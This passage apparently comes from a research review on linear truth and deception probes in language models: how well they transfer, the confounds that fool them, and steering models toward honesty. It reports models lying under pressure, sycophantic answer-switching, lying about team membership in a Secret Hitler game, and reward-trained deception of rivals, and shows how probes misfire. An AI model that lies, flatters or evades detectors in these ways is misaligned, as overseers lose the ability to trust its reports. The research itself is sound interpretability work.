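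They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task left out of training. For LLaMA2-7B-chat, accuracy was 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference of means, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. Logistic regression reached 79% when the training data included the test datasets, so the varied data restored only part of the lost accuracy. Variety mattered more than volume, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

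For some datasets, however, GPT-4 wrote the false answers and the true ones came from the dataset. A probe could do well on these by recognising which answers GPT-4 wrote, and this cue would also work on other datasets built the same way. Liu and colleagues mention that their data may contain noise, but they do not test whether their probes use this cue.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions, but generally not between these and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7.

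They also tried several ways to rescue transfer, and none worked:

- They trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.
- They looked for a weighted combination of the six other directions that would work on the seventh dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset to choose the weights.
- They replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose between them.

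The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. One used six training datasets and the other 41, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks. The labels also differ, because Azizian and colleagues let the model answer each question and labelled its answer correct or incorrect. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake may not represent that answer as false. A probe that predicts mistakes may instead detect uncertainty or signs that a question is difficult, and these could well differ between arithmetic and biology. Azizian and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model represents known falsehoods differently in each subject.

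"Orthogonal" is also too strong a word for some of these similarities. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 between two probes is therefore much higher than chance would produce, although it may not be enough for transfer.

### Counting, arithmetic and the wording of the prompt

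Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task more systematically, by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement:

| Task | Example | How well a probe trained on the same task works |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, a negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
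| Counting over five cities, or two counts over six | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Only in later layers, and less well |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Well, but only in later layers |
| Two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Poorly compared with one operation |

With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities and fell only slightly further with longer lists. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list.

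At layer 25, a probe trained on simple facts worked on negated and joined facts but much less well on tasks that required actual counting. A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The information needed to classify the five-city lists was therefore available, but training on the easier two-city lists had led to a different direction. For arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on problems with three.

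Results on the hardest tasks may also be poor because the models couldn't do the arithmetic. If a model has not worked out whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13, a probe can't detect whether the model represents the statement as true. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the models represented truth differently on harder tasks or failed to do the calculation. Harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

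The wording of the prompt also affected the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple, negated and joined facts were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. Probes trained on bare facts also became much less accurate at some layers when the question was added. But the question made some directions more general. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to facts without the question, but its average AUROC on simple, negated and joined facts was 0.96 with it.

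Poulis and colleagues ran controls to test which part of the prompt was responsible. The question had little effect on the direction without the word "Answer". Putting four random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, though by less, and did not bring the same improvement in transfer. So a change in the direction alone doesn't show that the model has started to assess truth, but the better transfer does seem to depend on asking it to. The pattern varied between model families, and in the Gemma models the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting.

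### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that work in only one, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using layer 33 of 80.

Their main dataset covers five kinds of truth:

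- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** telling the jury the correct information is not wrong.

They adapted the ethical set from an earlier benchmark. For the other sets, they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write both the true claims and the false versions, then filtered them by hand. The false versions vary in form, so the word "not" doesn't reveal which claims are false.

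Two further datasets concern lying. For **sycophantic lying**, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answers. They then asked again with a biography in which the user claims to be an expert and states a preferred answer. They labelled the reply a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Each lie is paired with an honest reply to the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from honest replies. The model switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so less often when it was confident.

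In the **expectation-inverted** dataset, every statement comes after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies and false ones as honest. These labels conflict with the belief-based definitions of honesty, so the dataset is more useful as a test of what a probe tracks. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank the examples in reverse, with an AUROC of 0, while one that tracked only the user's expectations would score 1.

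Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. On the expectation-inverted data, they may have tracked a mixture of literal truth and the user's expectations, or neither. A probe trained on expectation-inverted examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

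Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe for that dataset. So there is a direction that works on every dataset in this collection, even though training on one dataset at a time did not find it.

The direction cannot track literal truth alone, because it has to score true statements as honest in the main datasets and as dishonest when the user has asked for lies. It might partly track whether a statement gives the user what they asked for. In the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional data, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also gives the user what they asked for.

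### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity did not explain this pattern well, because it was close to zero for most pairs of probes, whether they transferred or not. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the many dimensions in which activations barely vary. Each activation in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine similarity.

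They therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary more:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all test activations. If Σ were the identity matrix, so that every dimension varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

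Suppose activations have only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 5) and the other (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But the second number hardly varies, so the disagreement about it has little effect on the scores. The Mahalanobis similarity is

(9 − 25 × 0.01) / (9 + 25 × 0.01) = 8.75 / 9.25 = 0.95

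The two probes will rank most examples in a similar order.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the formula, the numerator is the covariance of the scores, and the square roots are their standard deviations. If a probe trained on the test domain ranks the test examples well, another probe whose scores are highly correlated with the first probe's should rank them well too. A correlation near zero suggests an AUROC near 0.5, and a negative correlation suggests a reversed ranking.

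On the 70B model, Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues also simulated data from five distributions. The Mahalanobis version had an R² of at least 0.95 for all five, while the R² of the ordinary version ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

This explains transfer well but is less useful for predicting it. The calculation requires a probe trained on the target domain, and therefore labelled examples from that domain. Anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. Nobody can apply the formula to a kind of lie without first collecting examples of it.

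Near-zero ordinary cosine similarity between truth directions is, on its own, weak evidence that they fail to transfer. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and transfer, so it explained just 35% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.35). This limits what can be concluded from reports that truth directions are orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers to three question sets, on school science, biology and common misconceptions, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the ordinary cosines lie between −0.17 and 0.17, and none exceeds 0.31. The low AUROCs that Azizian and colleagues measured across tasks are better evidence that directions fail to transfer, because they do not depend on any measure of similarity.

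### Removing directions to see what remains

A joint probe shows that a general truth direction exists, but it does not show whether specific ones also exist. To find both kinds, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations in stages.

First, they trained a probe on all domains together and projected its direction out of every activation. They then trained a second probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process, so every direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four also worked well across the domains, so there is more than one general direction.

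They then removed these general directions, as well as directions shared by groups of domains, and trained a new probe on each domain. Each probe was still accurate in its own domain but close to chance in most others. The model's activations therefore contain domain-specific information that separates true from false.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. They used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased the information about truth in one domain, such as definitional claims, and retrained the probes for the other domains. The retrained probes stayed almost perfect in their own domains but fell to chance on the erased one. They now transferred to only some of the remaining domains, and the domains they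 lost depended on both the erased domain and the training domain.

When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, subspaces shared by three to six domains received the most capacity. A single direction shared by all domains wouldn't produce the results, because erasing it would ruin every probe, and neither would a separate direction for each domain, because the probes then wouldn't have transferred.

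These may not all be truth directions. A feature that separates true from false in only one dataset may reflect a quirk of how that dataset was written, even if it also works on held-out examples. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that claims written by a language model may contain such features.

### "None exists" and "this dataset did not find it"

If a direction computed from one dataset fails to transfer to another, a different direction may still work on both. In the Paris example, a probe trained on affirmative sentences scores at chance on negated ones, but the direction (1, 0) classifies all four sentences correctly.

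The stronger claim, that no general direction exists, would require evidence that training on both datasets together still fails to find a direction that works on both. In these experiments, joint training mostly succeeds. Even Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the probes trained on each one. That claim is therefore too strong for the kinds of truth and lying tested so far.

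A direction can work on every dataset in a collection without representing anything the datasets share. Suppose truth changes only the first number of a four-number activation in one task, only the second in another, and only the third in a third task. The three truth directions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and none transfers to the other tasks. Their sum, (1, 1, 1, 0), can separate true from false statements in all three tasks. On a new task in which truth changes only the fourth number, this sum would be no better than guessing.

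Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the seven separate weight vectors gave a probe about as good as one trained on all the data. A successful joint probe may therefore be a sum of separate solutions, and its success doesn't guarantee that it will detect a new kind of lie.

To tell a shared feature from such a sum, researchers need to leave a whole kind of task or lie out of training. Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on new tasks, and Ying and colleagues found transfer among five kinds of truth even without joint training. Both results suggest that statements of fact share some structure, but sycophantic lying and some of the mathematical tasks are largely outside it.

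There is also reason to expect a fairly general truth direction to form during training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In such text, the truth or falsity of earlier statements helps predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false. Ying and colleagues note that this theory leaves open whether one direction would cover many kinds of fact.

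### How chat training changes the directions

Probes transferred better to sycophantic lies in base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, than in chat models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also more similar in the base models.

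The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If giving in to the user no longer resembles stating a falsehood, a model that avoids falsehoods might still give in. But the evidence is only a correlation, because they did not change the geometry to see whether sycophancy changed. The result also depends on the settings, since in two pairs of Qwen models the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

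### Steering along general and specific directions

If a general truth direction exists, it might seem the natural choice for steering. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

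with and without a direction added at layer 15. A positive change means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while general ones lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general ones. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general ones made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one more.

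The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. Steering thus changed the model's confidence but did not reliably correct its mistakes.

The comparison also favours the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements and the test consists of factual questions. The general direction mixes in information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment shows that a direction that detects falsehood in many domains can steer poorly in one of them, but not that specific directions would work outside their own domain. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output.

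Marks and Tegmark had found much larger effects across topics, but on a different task. They showed LLaMA-2-13B statements about the meaning of Spanish words and asked it to label each one TRUE or FALSE. They then shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a direction computed from sentences about cities. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, and 0.85 when they also used negated sentences about cities to compute it. The logistic regression directions scored 0.13 and 0.33, respectively.

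A direction could influence how the model classifies a statement as true or false without helping it recall the particular name or date needed to answer a question. A large effect on labels also doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. The difference of means between probable and improbable text scored 0.70 on the same test, although probes trained on that text were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones on other datasets. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in these Spanish translations, so shifting the model's representation of probability could change its labels in the same way.

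## Control experiments: does the direction track honesty or something that accompanies it?

Properties other than probability can also accompany truth in the data used to compute a direction. A direction computed from instructions to be honest or dishonest may also respond to obedience, prompt format, role-play, or talk about lying. To separate honesty from these properties, researchers need examples in which honesty changes while the other property stays the same, or the reverse.

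### Obeying an instruction

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) examines how an instruction to lie affects a model's activations. Long, Fu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One prompt described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, another described just an assistant, and the third described a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt cut the Llama model's accuracy from 97% to 10%.

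Long and colleagues compared the truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of many thousands. The truthful and neutral prompts activated largely the same features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt sharply changed the feature activations, especially between layers 10 and 16 of the Llama model. Some features were active almost only under the truthful prompt and others almost only under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues describe these features as a compact "honesty subspace".

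However, the experiment does not control for obedience. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "incorrectly" and asks for a reversed answer, and a feature that responded to any of these would flip in the same way. A useful comparison would be a prompt that asks for reversed answers as an agreed code, which deceives nobody.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each of the three prompts to predict the model's answer, and all three probes worked. They infer that the model still represents the truth when told to deceive, and that later layers then select the opposite word. But a probe could do equally well by detecting the answer the model is about to give.

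Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate these two possibilities. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any such probe

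AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The game also assigns new letters to the two answers in every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to write.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals false answers in every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. That probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Still, a very low score on lies doesn't show that a model has hidden or lost the truth. The same effect could also produce the reversed rankings in the detection studies.

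Instructed pairs have a similar problem. A probe trained on them might detect the instruction to deceive or the lie itself. If d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under the two instructions, the two labels agree on a share of examples equal to

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Llama-3.1-8B lied at a rate of 0.118 under the honest instruction and 0.688 under the deceptive one, which gives γ = 0.785. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so γ is 1 and no test on those examples can distinguish the instruction label from the lying label. Models that follow instructions more reliably therefore provide less evidence about which label a probe detects. Jayabahu examined cases in which a model disobeyed the deceptive instruction and told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of these cases, and the probes' AUROCs for lying were 0.607 on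 one and 0.080 on the other.

von Klinski and colleagues tested obedience where nobody had asked for a lie. They gave the model a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the honesty probe of Zou and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.069, so it almost always scored the obedient wrong answer as more honest. Seven of the eight earlier probes fell below 0.5. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers in reverse on some of the other tests.

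*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets instructed pairs more favourably, mainly because the probes' performance depended far more on the instructions than on the facts. But the instructions also differ in tone and role, and the performance of a probe that picked up these differences would vary with the instructions too.

Seven control pairs about harmless behaviour, such as joking or protecting privacy, provide better evidence. The scores of the probes built from these pairs formed a separate cluster from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes do more than detect a changed instruction. The researchers also wrote test scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked among the best three on its own scenarios, compared with about 3 of 16 expected by chance. However, these scenarios again told the model to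 deceive, so a probe that detected the instruction could also pass.

Luikham compared lies told with and without an instruction. Removing the direction associated with the setting made the deception directions from the two kinds of scenario more alike, as would be expected if each deception direction mixes information about deception with information about how the researcher obtained it.

### The template

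*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports apparently perfect transfer across subjects. Nyoma collected Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two.

But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would get a perfect score in every subject. Nyoma warns of this and advises interpreting the result cautiously.

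The prompts for lies were also longer, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. In one test with this padding, a probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The result therefore did not depend on the difference in length, but the role-play prompt remained a possible confound.

To change the format, Nyoma added a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The test also covered models from three families, whose activations differ in size, so Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a family and 0.821 across families. The drop from 1.000 suggests that the original probes had partly relied on the template. The signal is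 still well above chance, but the model was told to mislead in both formats, so the signal could still come from that instruction.

Transfer between model families was also fragile. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler, the AUROC of one probe, trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to near 0. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it isn't clear whether the original score came from prompt length or the padding broke a valid probe.

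Nyoma also shuffled the labels 5,000 times and found that the scores between families were very unlikely to be due to chance. This test cannot rule out that a template explains the scores, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the template as well as their link to lying.

Steering honest runs with the direction made the model write incoherent, fiction-like text, with "Harmony" instead of Mercury and "Snowfall" instead of Everest. None of the eight answers was a plausible lie. The fiction game may have influenced the direction most, although a direction from the bluffing game worked no better.

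### Playing a character

Some detectors seem to score a reply by what the model's role calls for. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who may leave out or downplay information to protect the company. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard instructed-pairs probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

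von Klinski and colleagues tried to find out which aspect of a role misleads a probe. One test gives the model a character with a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and says that the character may or may not express it. A correct answer then contradicts the character's belief without disobeying anything. Another test uses worked examples with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The table compares these with the bracket test and with the test that places true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The numbers are AUROCs for scoring true answers as more honest than false ones, on Llama 3.3 70B.

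| Training data of the probe | Truth breaks a formatting rule | Truth is improbable | Truth contradicts the character's belief | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.069 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.170 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a motive (Apollo) | 0.393 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.819 |
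| True and false statements in a chat | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus true answers that disobey an instruction (von Klinski and colleagues) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

None of these probes simply tracks what the character believes, since a probe that did would score near 0 in the third column of numbers. A more plausible explanation for Apollo's instructed-pairs probe is that it tracks how improbable the true answer is.

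Obedience is also only part of the explanation. After a persona prompt, a true answer is out of character and therefore disobedient, yet Zou and colleagues' probe scored 0.824 there and 0.069 on the bracket test. Breaking a formatting rule may affect the activations quite differently from stepping out of a role.

The probe in the last row was trained on examples that included true answers disobeying an instruction, so its perfect scores on the first three tests are unsurprising. Its result on the personas is stronger evidence, because its training data contained no personas. But there are probably other confounds. Another detector works by asking the model whether it lied and reading the activation at the answer. On Gemma 4 31B, this detector was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 on the shared persona prompts.

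All of this assumes that a false statement in character counts as a lie, which Smith and colleagues doubt. They propose looking at how the behaviour changes with the listener. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it gives up or changes tactics when its owner is sceptical, that is some evidence that it responds to what the owner believes. Researchers could similarly vary what a model's listener already knows. A model trying to mislead should adapt, while one reciting a part would probably say the same thing regardless.

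### Mentioning deception

The 2023 detector reacted when a model talked about lying without actually lying. Testing for this requires text that mentions deception but contains none. Jayabahu ran a strict version of this test, placing replies that gave no value for the secret bit, and so could not be lies, after honest and deceptive instructions. Probes trained to tell the instructions apart still had AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when both the trials and the wording of the instructions were new. A probe can therefore score high on instructed pairs even when none of the replies are lies.

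False alarms on fiction also suggest that the direction tracks something that accompanies honesty. The standard probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* flagged many harmless replies in which the model wrote stories. The paper also cites an earlier analysis, which concluded that detectors based on the method of Zou and colleagues mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a detector would catch many lies, but it would be of little use on a system whose users also ask for stories.

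### Features labelled as deception

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the need for contrast pairs, because researchers don't have to specify in advance which features to find. But someone still has to work out what each feature represents. With tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each one.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels in an adaptation of the board game *Secret Hitler*. The model receives an invented record of earlier rounds and is told that it secretly leads one team. The other players demand to know its team. The rules forbid lying, but the next president can pardon it, so a lie is the easiest way to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

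In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of these lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The researchers then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but no setting stopped the model from lying about its team. They could keep the model from mentioning bananas by steering a feature labelled as bananas, so the technique can work on this model.

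One possible reason is that the labels describe text about deception. A feature that is active on news stories about betrayal may be labeled accurately and still be inactive when a model falsely says which team it is on. Alternatively, the model may represent the lie as a move in a game, in which case features for real deception might correctly stay inactive. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only two games.

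Unlabelled features worked better in a test on insider trading. Across 149 prompts, their overall pattern of activity separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But a model can make the trade without lying about it. In the 8B model, the features that best separated the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which suggests that they reflected the content and format of a trade.

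A feature's label is a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it on the behaviour they care about. The same applies to a contrast vector, which is named after the words in the prompts that produced it.

### Surface wording and context

A direction may also depend on how a statement is phrased. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so that any failure could not be explained by the probe having seen only normal text.

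Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Performance fell as the alterations made the text less probable to the model. Translation reduced performance more than its effect on probability would predict. The rate of decline varied widely between models and was highest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest.

Negation was an exception because it hardly affected a small neural-network probe trained on negated text. The model still separated true from false negated statements, so the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found may reflect what their probes had learned.

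These experiments concern truth rather than honesty, and some alterations may have made the statements hard to understand. A misspelt name, for example, can obscure what a statement is about. Even so, the experiments suggest another possible cause of failed transfer. If unusual wording weakens how well the model separates true statements from false ones, choosing better training data for the probe will not fully restore that separation.

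Earlier sentences also affect a statement's truth score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a statement and measured how much the score changed. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the score of "The children are wet", while an unrelated premise or a string of random characters should leave it unchanged. They divided the effect of the irrelevant text by the effect of the relevant premise, so a ratio of 1 means both changed the score equally.

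Many probes trained on statements without premises had ratios close to 1. On science questions in Llama-2 7B, one logistic regression probe had a ratio of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still a large effect for text that should have none. An honesty score could similarly rise or fall during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the reply.

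When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations along these directions towards "false" in Llama-2 13B, the truth scores of statements that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of statements that contradicted it rose. The model therefore seems to use something along these directions when it draws inferences, even though irrelevant text also changes the scores.

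### Controls that a claim should pass

- **Random vectors of equal length.** Steering with a random vector at the same strength should have much less effect. Otherwise, the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.
- **Shuffled labels.** A direction computed from randomly assigned labels should detect nothing on new examples. This exposes overfitting, though not a template that always accompanies the lies.
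- **A changed format.** The direction should work on lies that a different kind of prompt produced, with honest replies available in both formats.
- **Inverted expectations.** When the user has asked for falsehoods, as in the expectation-inverted dataset of Ying and colleagues, the ranking of true and false statements shows whether the score follows the facts or the request.
- **A check of belief.** Researchers should establish outside the test what the model believes, and consider whether the test prompt changed the belief.
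- **Unrelated text that mentions lying.** An honest summary of a fraud trial should score about the same as an honest summary of a football match.

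## Steering experiments: does the vector make a model more honest on new tasks?

Passing these controls as a detector doesn't guarantee that a direction will affect what the model says, and a direction that fails them might still be useful for steering. The steering experiments of 2023 don't settle whether steering makes a model more honest, because they mostly measured accuracy on factual questions. Researchers have since steered models that were given a reason to lie, but when such a model lies less often, it is hard to tell why. It may have become more honest, started to evade questions, or lost track of the instruction to lie.

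### How MASK counts lies

Several of these experiments use MASK, a benchmark from Ren and colleagues. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate whether the claim is true. For example, the system prompt may privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else, or the user may ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. People wrote these prompts because those written by language models were poor and repetitive.

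The scoring has four steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In separate conversations, neutral questions establish what the model believes about the same claim.
3. Another language model reduces both the statement and the belief to a value, such as "was above 5%".
4. A program compares the two values and records a lie if they differ.

If the model avoids a clear statement or shows no consistent belief, the program records neither a lie nor an honest answer. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

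MASK looks only for explicit falsehoods. A model that replaces a lie with a misleading omission gets a better score.

The headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. This can make a large difference. Llama 3.2 1B lies on only 13.1% of examples and therefore scores 86.9, but it clearly states what it believes on only 13.9%. The table gives the unsteered results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, followed by two invented outcomes of steering:

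| | States its belief | Evades or has no consistent belief | Lies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured without steering | 24.7% | 30.4% | 44.9% | 55.1 |
| Invented: 25 points of lies become honest statements | 49.7% | 30.4% | 19.9% | 80.1 |
| Invented: 25 points of lies become evasions | 24.7% | 55.4% | 19.9% | 80.1 |

The score is the same in both invented cases, though the model is more forthcoming in only one of them.

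Ren and colleagues tried representation engineering, using the low-rank adapters that Zou and colleagues had trained to imitate contrast vectors. The adapters improved the score by 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 13.1% for Llama-2-13B. A system prompt asking for honesty improved it by 12.2% for the 7B model and 8.8% for the 13B model. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, and some of the improvement may have come from evasion.

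### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports much larger gains. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B with an honesty vector computed from 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt tells the model about a specific failure in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and an affected user asks about it. Each system prompt has two versions that differ only at the end, where one tells the model to give a truthful account and the other to dodge the question. The model writes its own reply to each version, so the dishonest examples contain actual attempts to conceal something.

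Herbster and colleagues average the activations over each reply and fit a logistic regression. Earlier studies found that logistic regression directions steer poorly, but for Llama this direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference of means, so the choice between the two methods probably mattered little.

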